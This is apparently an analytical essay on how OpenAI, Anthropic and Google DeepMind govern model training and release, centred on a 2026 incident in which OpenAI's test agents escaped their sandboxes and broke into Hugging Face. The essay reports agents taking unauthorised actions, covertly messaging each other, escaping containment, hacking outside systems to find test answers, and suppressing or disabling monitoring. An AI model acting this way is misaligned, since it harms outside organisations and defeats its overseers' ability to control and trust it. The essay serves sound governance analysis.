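On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's researchers had raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report in Newsday. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against its tendency to take unauthorised actions. Scientists who commented on the decision also discussed whether the model accurately told users what it had done, which matters when an agent has access to someone's files and accounts.

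The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. Both can be true if the company planned to fix the problem in a later version. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so management came to consider a later model good enough, but the launch alone doesn't establish whether the SSC agreed.

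The available evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff and management made the decision on GPT-6.1. Researchers raised the problem, and the head of safety systems explained the outcome. The Associated Press report did not mention the SSC. The committee may have requested the delay, endorsed it or only heard about it. Management might also have stopped the model before it reached the committee. That would not reflect badly on anyone, because if staff do their jobs well, most unsuitable models should never reach an outside review.

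OpenAI had other reasons to publicise its caution. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and Altman had recently joined calls for the industry to slow down. But the delay probably also hurt the company, because it left OpenAI without a new model the day before its annual developer conference. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the delay before OpenAI announced it, which makes it less likely that the announcement was staged.

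Outside scientists mostly welcomed the decision but wanted to know more about how OpenAI had made it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made" and called for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable rules from governments. Neither mentioned the SSC in the published comments, though it had authority over OpenAI's releases and its main advantage was supposed to be its independence from management. Because the committee operates in confidence, it can do little to reassure outsiders even if it restrains the company.

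### Has any release gone ahead without the committee?

| Release | What OpenAI did | The SSC's part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Released it after a week of hurried tests | None, since it did not yet exist |
| o1, September 2024 | Released a first version on 12 September | Reviewed the launch criteria and test results, at an undisclosed date |
| Two unnamed models, before 12 May 2026 | Apparently delayed them | Formally requested the delays, according to Kolter |
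| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Released it despite later claims of missing safeguards | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Released it after several weeks' delay | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Held it back | Unknown |

None of these cases meets the conditions for a bypass. OpenAI released GPT-4o before the SSC existed, and critics of GPT-5.3-Codex complained about its safeguards, not about a missing approval. Kolter testified that there was no pushback, which is evidence that OpenAI did not override a request from the committee for releases before May 2026. There is no comparable statement about the Astra releases.

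OpenAI's announcements don't mention the SSC, but this is very weak evidence that the committee was not involved in the decisions. OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to publishing the committee's view, and Kolter considers the proceedings confidential. OpenAI would therefore probably have published similar posts about Astra whether the committee had approved the release, reluctantly accepted it or never seen it. For the same reason, OpenAI's silence is not a sign that the committee approved.

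The lack of any leak about the committee being overruled is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI's employees have often talked to journalists, and any of the SSC's members could resign in protest. But outsiders took about a year and a half to learn that the India test had lacked the DSB's approval, and 16 months to learn of the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. So an override of the SSC in 2024 would probably be public by now, while one in 2026 could easily still be secret.

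OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing anything about how its models work. It must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, with the first due around the end of October 2026, and Not For Private Gain asked it to include when and how the SSC had delayed releases or required changes. Kolter has already disclosed in open court how many formal delays there were. If OpenAI also gave each model's name and the date of the SSC's decision, the public could check whether the SSC had signed off before the release.

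## The Hugging Face breach and the limits of a veto over release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the SSC's power to halt a release could not have prevented the breach.

### How the tests went wrong

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach to training runs in May and June. Many of the agents were meant to work separately and without internet access. They found they could leave each other messages in a shared service that supplied them with software, and by 26 May they had also used it to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next incident did not know what the messages meant.

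On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity that staff traced to a cybersecurity test, in which agents had to find and exploit software flaws. Not For Private Gain points out that staff advised that stopping it "was not required". A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to their test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

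A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. OpenAI had weakened both models' refusals to help with hacking to measure their full ability, so even a careful review of the customer version of Sol would have missed much of the danger from the version being tested. The Preparedness Framework has a related weakness. Its stricter rules apply once a model reaches a risk threshold, but OpenAI has to test the model to find out whether it has, and in this case the test caused the damage.

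The release schedule seems to have affected the tests, although nobody was deciding on a release. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the breach, that they worried OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. If the SSC had refused to sign off on any model tested without monitoring, the executives would have had a commercial reason to listen. They would have had less reason to monitor a prototype that never needed the SSC's agreement.

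### What the committee was told

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was reviewing the breach with outside advisers and "with oversight from" the SSC. It was also regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions on its research systems. A week later it added that it would discuss the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published in August, the company's safety governance processes had covered the investigation and the repairs. The report describes the SSC's general role but does not mention any request or decision by the committee.

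All of these statements concern the aftermath. It is unclear when the SSC first heard that agents were escaping their test environments. Management did not link the escapes to Hugging Face until 20 July, so the committee could hardly have known about the attack much earlier. But staff had seen forbidden internet access in May, investigated an alarm in June and opened a security incident on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes a separate case in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it left its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI could have briefed the SSC on any of these events, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose whether it did. Kolter's right to see what the company's directors see would have helped only if somebody had told the directors.

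The SSC is an awkward overseer for part of this investigation because its own oversight is one of the things worth investigating. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check OpenAI's account of what the agents did, and METR and the research group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, but neither task covered what the directors knew. OpenAI's technical report leaves the company's response to early warnings largely to a separate review, which was still under way in August.

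### Whether this was the committee's job

The MOU, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, gives the SSC oversight of safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Training a prototype and testing its hacking skills are development in the ordinary sense. But the committee's known work before the breach was about launches, such as the review of o1 and the two formal requests for delay.

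One can therefore conclude that the SSC failed. It had authority over development and could demand reports, and paragraph 11 of the MOU lets it require safety measures short of halting a release. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it ran them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. Requiring OpenAI to run them on the tests that led to the breach as well would probably have made a difference. The company later estimated that its improved monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The SSC could have found this gap by asking for a list of places where the monitors were switched off, without knowing which flaws the agents would exploit.

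Such a requirement would have taken extra computing power. In its August announcement on pacing development, OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power being monitored. A manager with a launch date might well resist that overhead, whereas the SSC's members are not allowed to weigh stockholders' interests when they consider safety.

The other conclusion is that OpenAI and the committee did not, in practice, treat research as part of the task. OpenAI had described the SSC's role mainly in terms of launches, and the MOU's only example of a measure the committee can require is halting a release. Four part-time directors could not have followed every test. Only four days passed between the restart on 7 July and the break-in, and the people in charge of the response did not understand what they were dealing with.

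The second account better fits what happened in July, on the evidence so far. The SSC still bears some of the blame, because the text allowed it to look further and its members could have asked to. If OpenAI told the committee about the agents' internet access in May and the committee did nothing, it failed badly. If nobody told it, most of the blame lies with management, though a committee that oversees development should have had a rule requiring prompt notice of such events.

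State officials have sometimes blurred the line between testing and release. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states wanted answers about an experimental model that OpenAI had "released" in July. OpenAI had not made the model available to anyone outside the company. If it had, the SSC would have had clear authority to intervene. OpenAI's own rules have a similar gap. The Preparedness Framework covers models that only staff use, but the Frontier Governance Framework, the one California can fine OpenAI for breaking, applies largely to models deployed externally, according to Not For Private Gain.

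### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing powerful models without adequate safeguards. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its precautions were insufficient.

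According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number is hard to interpret without a breakdown, because it could include brief escapes that harmed nobody as well as attacks on other organisations. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

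Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, and the state is also seeking civil penalties (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

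Pusateri has a point about other companies, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. But those incidents do not explain why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. Published reports also do not settle whether it withheld other information from the state.

The lawsuit does not appear to be an attempt to enforce the MOU. Its title page cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, and the complaint's introduction mentions neither the MOU nor the SSC. That may be good tactics, because the MOU binds the nonprofit and sets no penalty, and a case built on it could turn into an argument over what "safety and security" means in a confidential contract. Under the laws Bonta chose, the state can seek penalties and orders against the company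 directly. The Foundation, the SSC's parent organisation, is still a defendant in a case over safety failures, but the introduction treats the nonprofit and the company as one and does not describe what the nonprofit itself did wrong.

If Bonta wins, a judge could impose conditions on training and testing, which would fill part of the gap left by a veto over release. But courts are slow, and the state didn't sue until four months after the breach.

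### The pauses and the new reviews

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running on research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused some training of its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the company's first pause in any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI had a second reason to slow down, since it had concluded on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. It restarted the largest run on 28 August.

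Another escape followed on 20 September. A research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in internet address filtering, and a mechanism for stopping it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. It said publicly that work would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", the Associated Press reported. The pause ended on 1 October.

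By then OpenAI had come to favour stricter conditions on model training itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) before continuing it. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI presented this as a goal it was working towards.

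Under the three-stage system that OpenAI described in November, a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The people known to have the power to stop a model differ by stage.

| Stage | Who can stop the model inside the company | What an outside body can do |
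|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Safety, security and research staff on call; management | The SSC oversees development, but its power to stop a run is uncertain |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The SSC oversees management's decisions; it is unclear whether it must approve them |
| Release | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The SSC can halt the release and may have to approve it |

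A body outside management has a clearly documented power to stop a model only at release. That body is the SSC, but three of its five members are also directors of the company. The outside assessors embedded in OpenAI since November cannot stop a model at any stage.

The review before internal deployment matters because agents that staff use can have access to the company's own code and systems. According to Boone's account of the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. If an outside body first sees such a model shortly before its release, staff may already have been using it for months.

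Leaving emergency stops to staff makes sense because they can act quickly. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A committee of part-time directors could rarely meet that quickly, and waiting for its permission would make the system more dangerous.

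Restarting is different, because a stopped run can wait for a meeting. After the breach, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it, which suggests the rules in July were not clear enough. The decision to resume tests on 7 July was the last obvious chance to prevent the attack, and an outsider might have asked why the agents had been trying to reach the internet and whether the repair would hold. OpenAI made similar decisions when it resumed training in August and October. If the SSC's approval right covers development, OpenAI should have obtained the committee's agreement both times, but its August announcement does not mention the committee, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that agreement.

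## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has the right to elect a majority of the company's directors. With one narrow exception, it has no vote on whether Anthropic releases a model. It can also influence training and internal testing through the directors, but its members may hear of a launch only after management has approved it.

### Trustees and directors

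Anthropic created the trust in 2023. Like OpenAI Group, the company is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, but directors elected by investors may be reluctant to disappoint them. Anthropic therefore gave the trust a new class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by Anthropic's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the stock at first let the trustees choose one of five directors, rising in stages to three. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic promised that they would choose a majority within four years.

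The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. They hold no equity in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). In July, Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve (Anthropic, 2026). In late October, the other trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health specialist who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026). One seat was empty at that time.

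Investors have no vote on who becomes a trustee, but the founders helped select the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said this could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The trust now has the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. In October 2026 it had filled three of those seats, with Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. The fourth had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, its president, Daniela Amodei, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trust had therefore been without the board majority it was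 entitled to for at least five months. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), points out that the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

### What the share offering changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and went public on 19 November. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust keeps its right to elect and remove a majority of the board, and the seven founders get a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Ordinary stockholders therefore cannot elect anyone the founders oppose.

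The trust has less freedom over one of its four seats, which belongs to a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. If the trust names someone to that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. So the trust freely controls three seats and the founders' votes control three more, and the designated director is likely the swing vote in a dispute. This is probably what Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, meant by writing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

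A good argument for such a check is that, without it, five people who choose their own successors could take control of one of the world's most valuable companies. The vote also gives employees a formal way to exert pressure that they would exert anyway, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they helped undo Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave. But employees who own stock would lose money if a long delay lowered its price, so they are not obviously the right people to settle a disagreement about safety.

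Investors may also be able to change the trust itself. Anthropic's lawyers wrote in 2023 that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, and called this a "failsafe". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not tell how strong the trust was while its terms remained secret. This criticism was fair until October 2026, when Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus. Stokel-Walker says the structure would be very difficult to change because several parties would have to agree.

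Outside stockholders will find it hard to enforce the agreement. An investor or group must hold at least 10 per cent of a defined pool of voting shares for a year before suing, and keep that stake until the case ends (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected, that could mean shares worth around $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement, so in practice enforcement will probably depend on them.

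The balance of power is likely to shift towards the trust as the founders leave. Once most of them have left and their special share no longer exists, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but regards it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees' backgrounds fit that description, although the prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have.

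### The trust's part in release decisions

Four days before the filing, the *Wall Street Journal* described the trust as able to block important company decisions, in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The closest the trust comes to such a power over model releases is a clause in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic added the clause in February 2026, in the same revision that dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

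Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, staff tested a new model against risk thresholds and wrote a report on the results. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether to deploy it. If they chose to proceed, they had to share their decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the trust "before moving forward". The trustees could object, but the release procedure gave them no vote and set no minimum time for them to read the report before release.

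The 2025 policy gave an objecting trustee a standard to cite. Anthropic had promised to restrict deployment and further training if a model crossed a threshold and the company could not show that the required safeguards were in place. It had also promised to pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

Version 3.0 replaced that promise. Anthropic's reasoning, repeated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that a company that pauses alone lets the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic therefore now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits to delaying a very capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The other is when every competitor with such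 a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances, though it does not commit to doing so.

The revision also changed when the trust learns of decisions. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which assess the company's models together every three to six months rather than at each release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report and then "promptly share" it with the board and the trust. So the trust lost its right to see the report on a model before Anthropic deployed it.

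In return, the trust gained a conditional right of approval. If a marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to move forward, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Such an analysis is an argument that a company's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models unavoidably pose similar risks. For example, if Anthropic found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, management would need the trust's agreement to release it mainly on the grounds that a rival's model was just as dangerous.

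An outside check makes sense here because a company under commercial pressure can almost always point to a reckless competitor, and its managers are badly placed to judge whether the comparison is honest or an excuse. The clause also partly makes up for Anthropic's weaker promise to pause, since it applies to the kind of reasoning that led the company to weaken that promise.

But management has considerable control over whether the clause applies. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether an argument played a "major" role. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the approval as necessary whenever a decision rests "partly" on marginal risk. That would be stronger than Anthropic's actual rule, which requires only extra disclosure for partial reliance.

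The clause also requires the trust's approval for a Risk Report rather than for a model release. When Anthropic publicly deploys a much more capable model between Risk Reports, it publishes a separate analysis, often in the system card, and the clause does not mention those analyses. Read literally, the clause could allow Anthropic to launch the model first and seek the trust's approval when the next Risk Report is due, although the phrase "a decision to move forward" suggests that approval should come first.

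Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes that the trust has had regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026. The trust can also require an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Reviewers are asked to comment within 30 days, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay a release until they do.

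| Version | When the trust hears of a decision | What needs the trust's approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Before Anthropic goes ahead | No part of the release procedure |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promptly after management approves a Risk Report | A Risk Report, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| 3.2, April 2026 | As in 3.0, with regular briefings as well | As in 3.0, and the choice of outside reviewers |

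Version 3.4, from July, keeps the terms of 3.2, and in late October Sharma still described the approval clause as current. The trust has no veto over the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. If the trustees objected to a revision, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

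### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The company could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. Version 2.2 had removed attacks by sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to cover, because Anthropic judged that they were not a major part of the danger at this level.

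The policy required management to send the trust its decision and the supporting reports before the launch. A record of this would show that Anthropic followed the requirement, but not that the trustees agreed, because nobody had to ask them. The trust could have acted on an objection only by persuading management or using its influence over the board.

In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose to release Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. It cited the model's hacking ability as the reason. A body with the right to approve releases would still have had to agree to this limited release.

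The trust had no such right, and its conditional approval probably did not apply either. Version 3.4's capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their operators, and automated research, but not hacking. According to Sharma, the prospectus describes a separate practice in which an internal team studies how each new model could help cyberattackers before release, and the company then decides case by case whether to delay, restrict or withhold it. The limited release of Mythos fits that practice. It is evidence that Anthropic's management will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety, but it is little evidence of whether the trust could impose one if management objected.

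### Electing directors or vetoing releases

One argument for the trust's design is that a board has broad control over a company. Directors can set the budget for safety research, order better monitoring of internal tests, rewrite the release policy and dismiss the chief executive. The breach of Hugging Face began in OpenAI's research systems, where it was unclear whether the company's Safety and Security Committee could stop a run. A board majority could, because its authority covers the whole company. Directors also work with management all year and can change a plan long before a model is finished.

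Five part-time trustees could hardly review each launch at a company that releases models every few months, but they can judge whether the directors are asking good questions without being experts on every model. The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Both hold board seats that the trust fills, so the trust's closest link to a launch is probably through them.

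The trust's weakness is that it would be slow to block a release. Suppose the trustees learn on a Monday that Anthropic will launch a model on Friday, and they think its safeguards are poor. They can call the directors they elected, but directors owe their duties to the company and don't take orders from the trust. If those directors disagree, the trustees have to remove them, find replacements and hope that the new board stops the launch in time. If the outcome depends on the designated seat, the employees may have to vote as well. The five-month vacancy suggests that this process could take too long, although choosing a permanent director before a share offering takes longer than removing one in an emergency.

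Removing directors is also a drastic response to one questionable launch. Trustees who object to a single model may reasonably decide that removal would do more harm than the launch, and management can expect them to reach that conclusion.

Even the board's role in a launch is loosely defined. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus did not seem to contain an explicit mandate to defer to the board over a dangerous model. A board can overrule a chief executive without such a mandate, but it first has to know about the launch and call a vote. Sharma wants companies to decide in advance who can impose a pause, what would end it and who may override it, and to record the reasons for any override before the release.

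Anthropic says that the trust advises the board and management in addition to electing directors, and calls it "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The April 2026 changes make that claim more convincing, because trustees who receive regular briefings can raise a concern weeks before a launch, but the changes give them no way to make the company act on it.

No rule requires the trust to agree to an ordinary Anthropic release, so "release without sign-off" cannot apply to the trust in those cases. If Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4 before sending the trust its decision, it would only have failed to notify the trust. The exception is a release that depends mainly on a marginal risk argument. Launching one before the trust had approved the Risk Report would bypass the trust, at least if the rule means that approval must come first. It is unclear whether the approval requirement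 has ever applied. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation behind its new approach, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen".

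## Google DeepMind's ethics board and the release rules of other developers

Nine years before Anthropic set up its trust, the founders of DeepMind tried to keep Google from having sole control of their most powerful technology. Google agreed to an ethics board, but nobody has shown that the board ever reviewed a release. An internal forum now approves Google DeepMind's models, and most other developers' published policies also leave release decisions to management.

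### The board DeepMind asked for

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. Reports of the sale mentioned an ethics board that DeepMind had pushed for, which would set rules for how Google could use the technology.

The board's powers apparently went further. In March 2019, Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. Under the contract, if DeepMind ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could match people at any intellectual task, the ethics board would control the core technology. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep the technology from Google.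 DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement, so the account of its terms rests on anonymous sources.

Control of the technology would have given the board more power than a veto over its release, because the board could presumably also have decided who used it inside Google. But that power would have begun only once AGI existed. DeepMind had built nothing close to AGI by 2019, so the contract, as described, gave the board no say over anything that DeepMind or Google had launched. It is also unclear who would have decided that AGI had arrived. If Google made that decision, it could have kept control by denying that a system was AGI.

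Neither company published the board's membership, but a second source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on it. They were outside Google's management but ran DeepMind, so the board was better suited to protecting DeepMind from Google than to restraining DeepMind.

The board seems to have met at least once, at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, attended, and then backed OpenAI, which launched in December 2015. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, as quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, describes Hassabis's anger that they had used what they heard "to double-cross him". That is Hassabis's side of the story, and Musk also objected to the view of Google's co-founder Larry Page that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. The episode shows a difficulty with outside overseers, since people who know enough to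 judge a laboratory's plans may have reasons to compete with it. Nobody seems to have documented a second meeting or any decision by the board.

More is known about a separate panel at DeepMind Health, a division that worked with British hospitals. Suleyman set it up to scrutinise the division because the division handled patients' data. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 over concerns that the panel was just for show. According to Hodson's sources, Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and Suleyman scoffed at the request. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, the panel's chair, thought the panel was more radical than Bracken had expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

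Huppert had a point, since the SSC's proceedings are confidential and outsiders can learn little about its work. But speaking openly did not give the panel control over DeepMind Health. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice.

### How the bid for independence ended

DeepMind's managers also wanted a legal structure that would make the whole company more independent. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

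Alphabet's refusal was understandable. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 alone, and few owners would cover such losses and then give up control of the results. But a board of Google executives could not do what the founders had wanted in 2014, which was to prevent Google from having sole control of the technology.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an effort to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Neither company appears to have said what became of the 2014 agreement.

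In 2019 Hodson listed Hassabis's other sources of influence as the loyalty of DeepMind's researchers, good publicity and the sympathy of Page, then Alphabet's chief executive. These depended on particular people staying in their posts. Page stepped down that December. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become Google DeepMind's chairman. He may not have lost influence, since he also became Alphabet's chief scientist, but a chairman's influence does not give him a written right to stop a launch.

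In March 2019 Google also announced a public council of outsiders, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members would advise Google on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, but would have no power over releases. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

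### Who approves a Gemini release

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) states that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", but does not name the forum's members. On paper, this gives the forum more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only advises. However, the forum is part of the company that built the model, so it is not an outside body.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets more detailed rules for dangerous models. It defines risk thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. The April 2026 version added lower "Tracked" levels for some of these risks. Once a model reaches either kind of level, Google DeepMind may deploy it externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For a Critical level, that body must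 also consider a safety case.

The framework covers small tests, which the published descriptions of the DSB did not. Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment of a model's abilities for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, but only if the governance function accepts the risk. Under this rule, a product team could not run a test like Microsoft's in India on its own authority. The framework also requires the governance function's agreement for high-risk internal deployments of models that reach the levels for AI research or misalignment, which addresses some of the risk that a veto over release does not.

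It is hard to tell which body is the governance function. Version 2.0 of the framework named three that might review a model: the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0, from September 2025, dropped the names. The April 2026 update added a one-paragraph governance section that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no body. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis that otherwise judged the update an improvement, called this section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgement. The Launch Review forum is presumably the governance function for at least some releases, but an outsider who suspected that a release had skipped its review could not be sure whose approval to look for.

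The governance function can consider whether another company has already released a similar model with weaker safeguards, in which case Google's release may add little risk. Unlike Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind's framework never requires an outside body to approve such an argument. Google DeepMind can also accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

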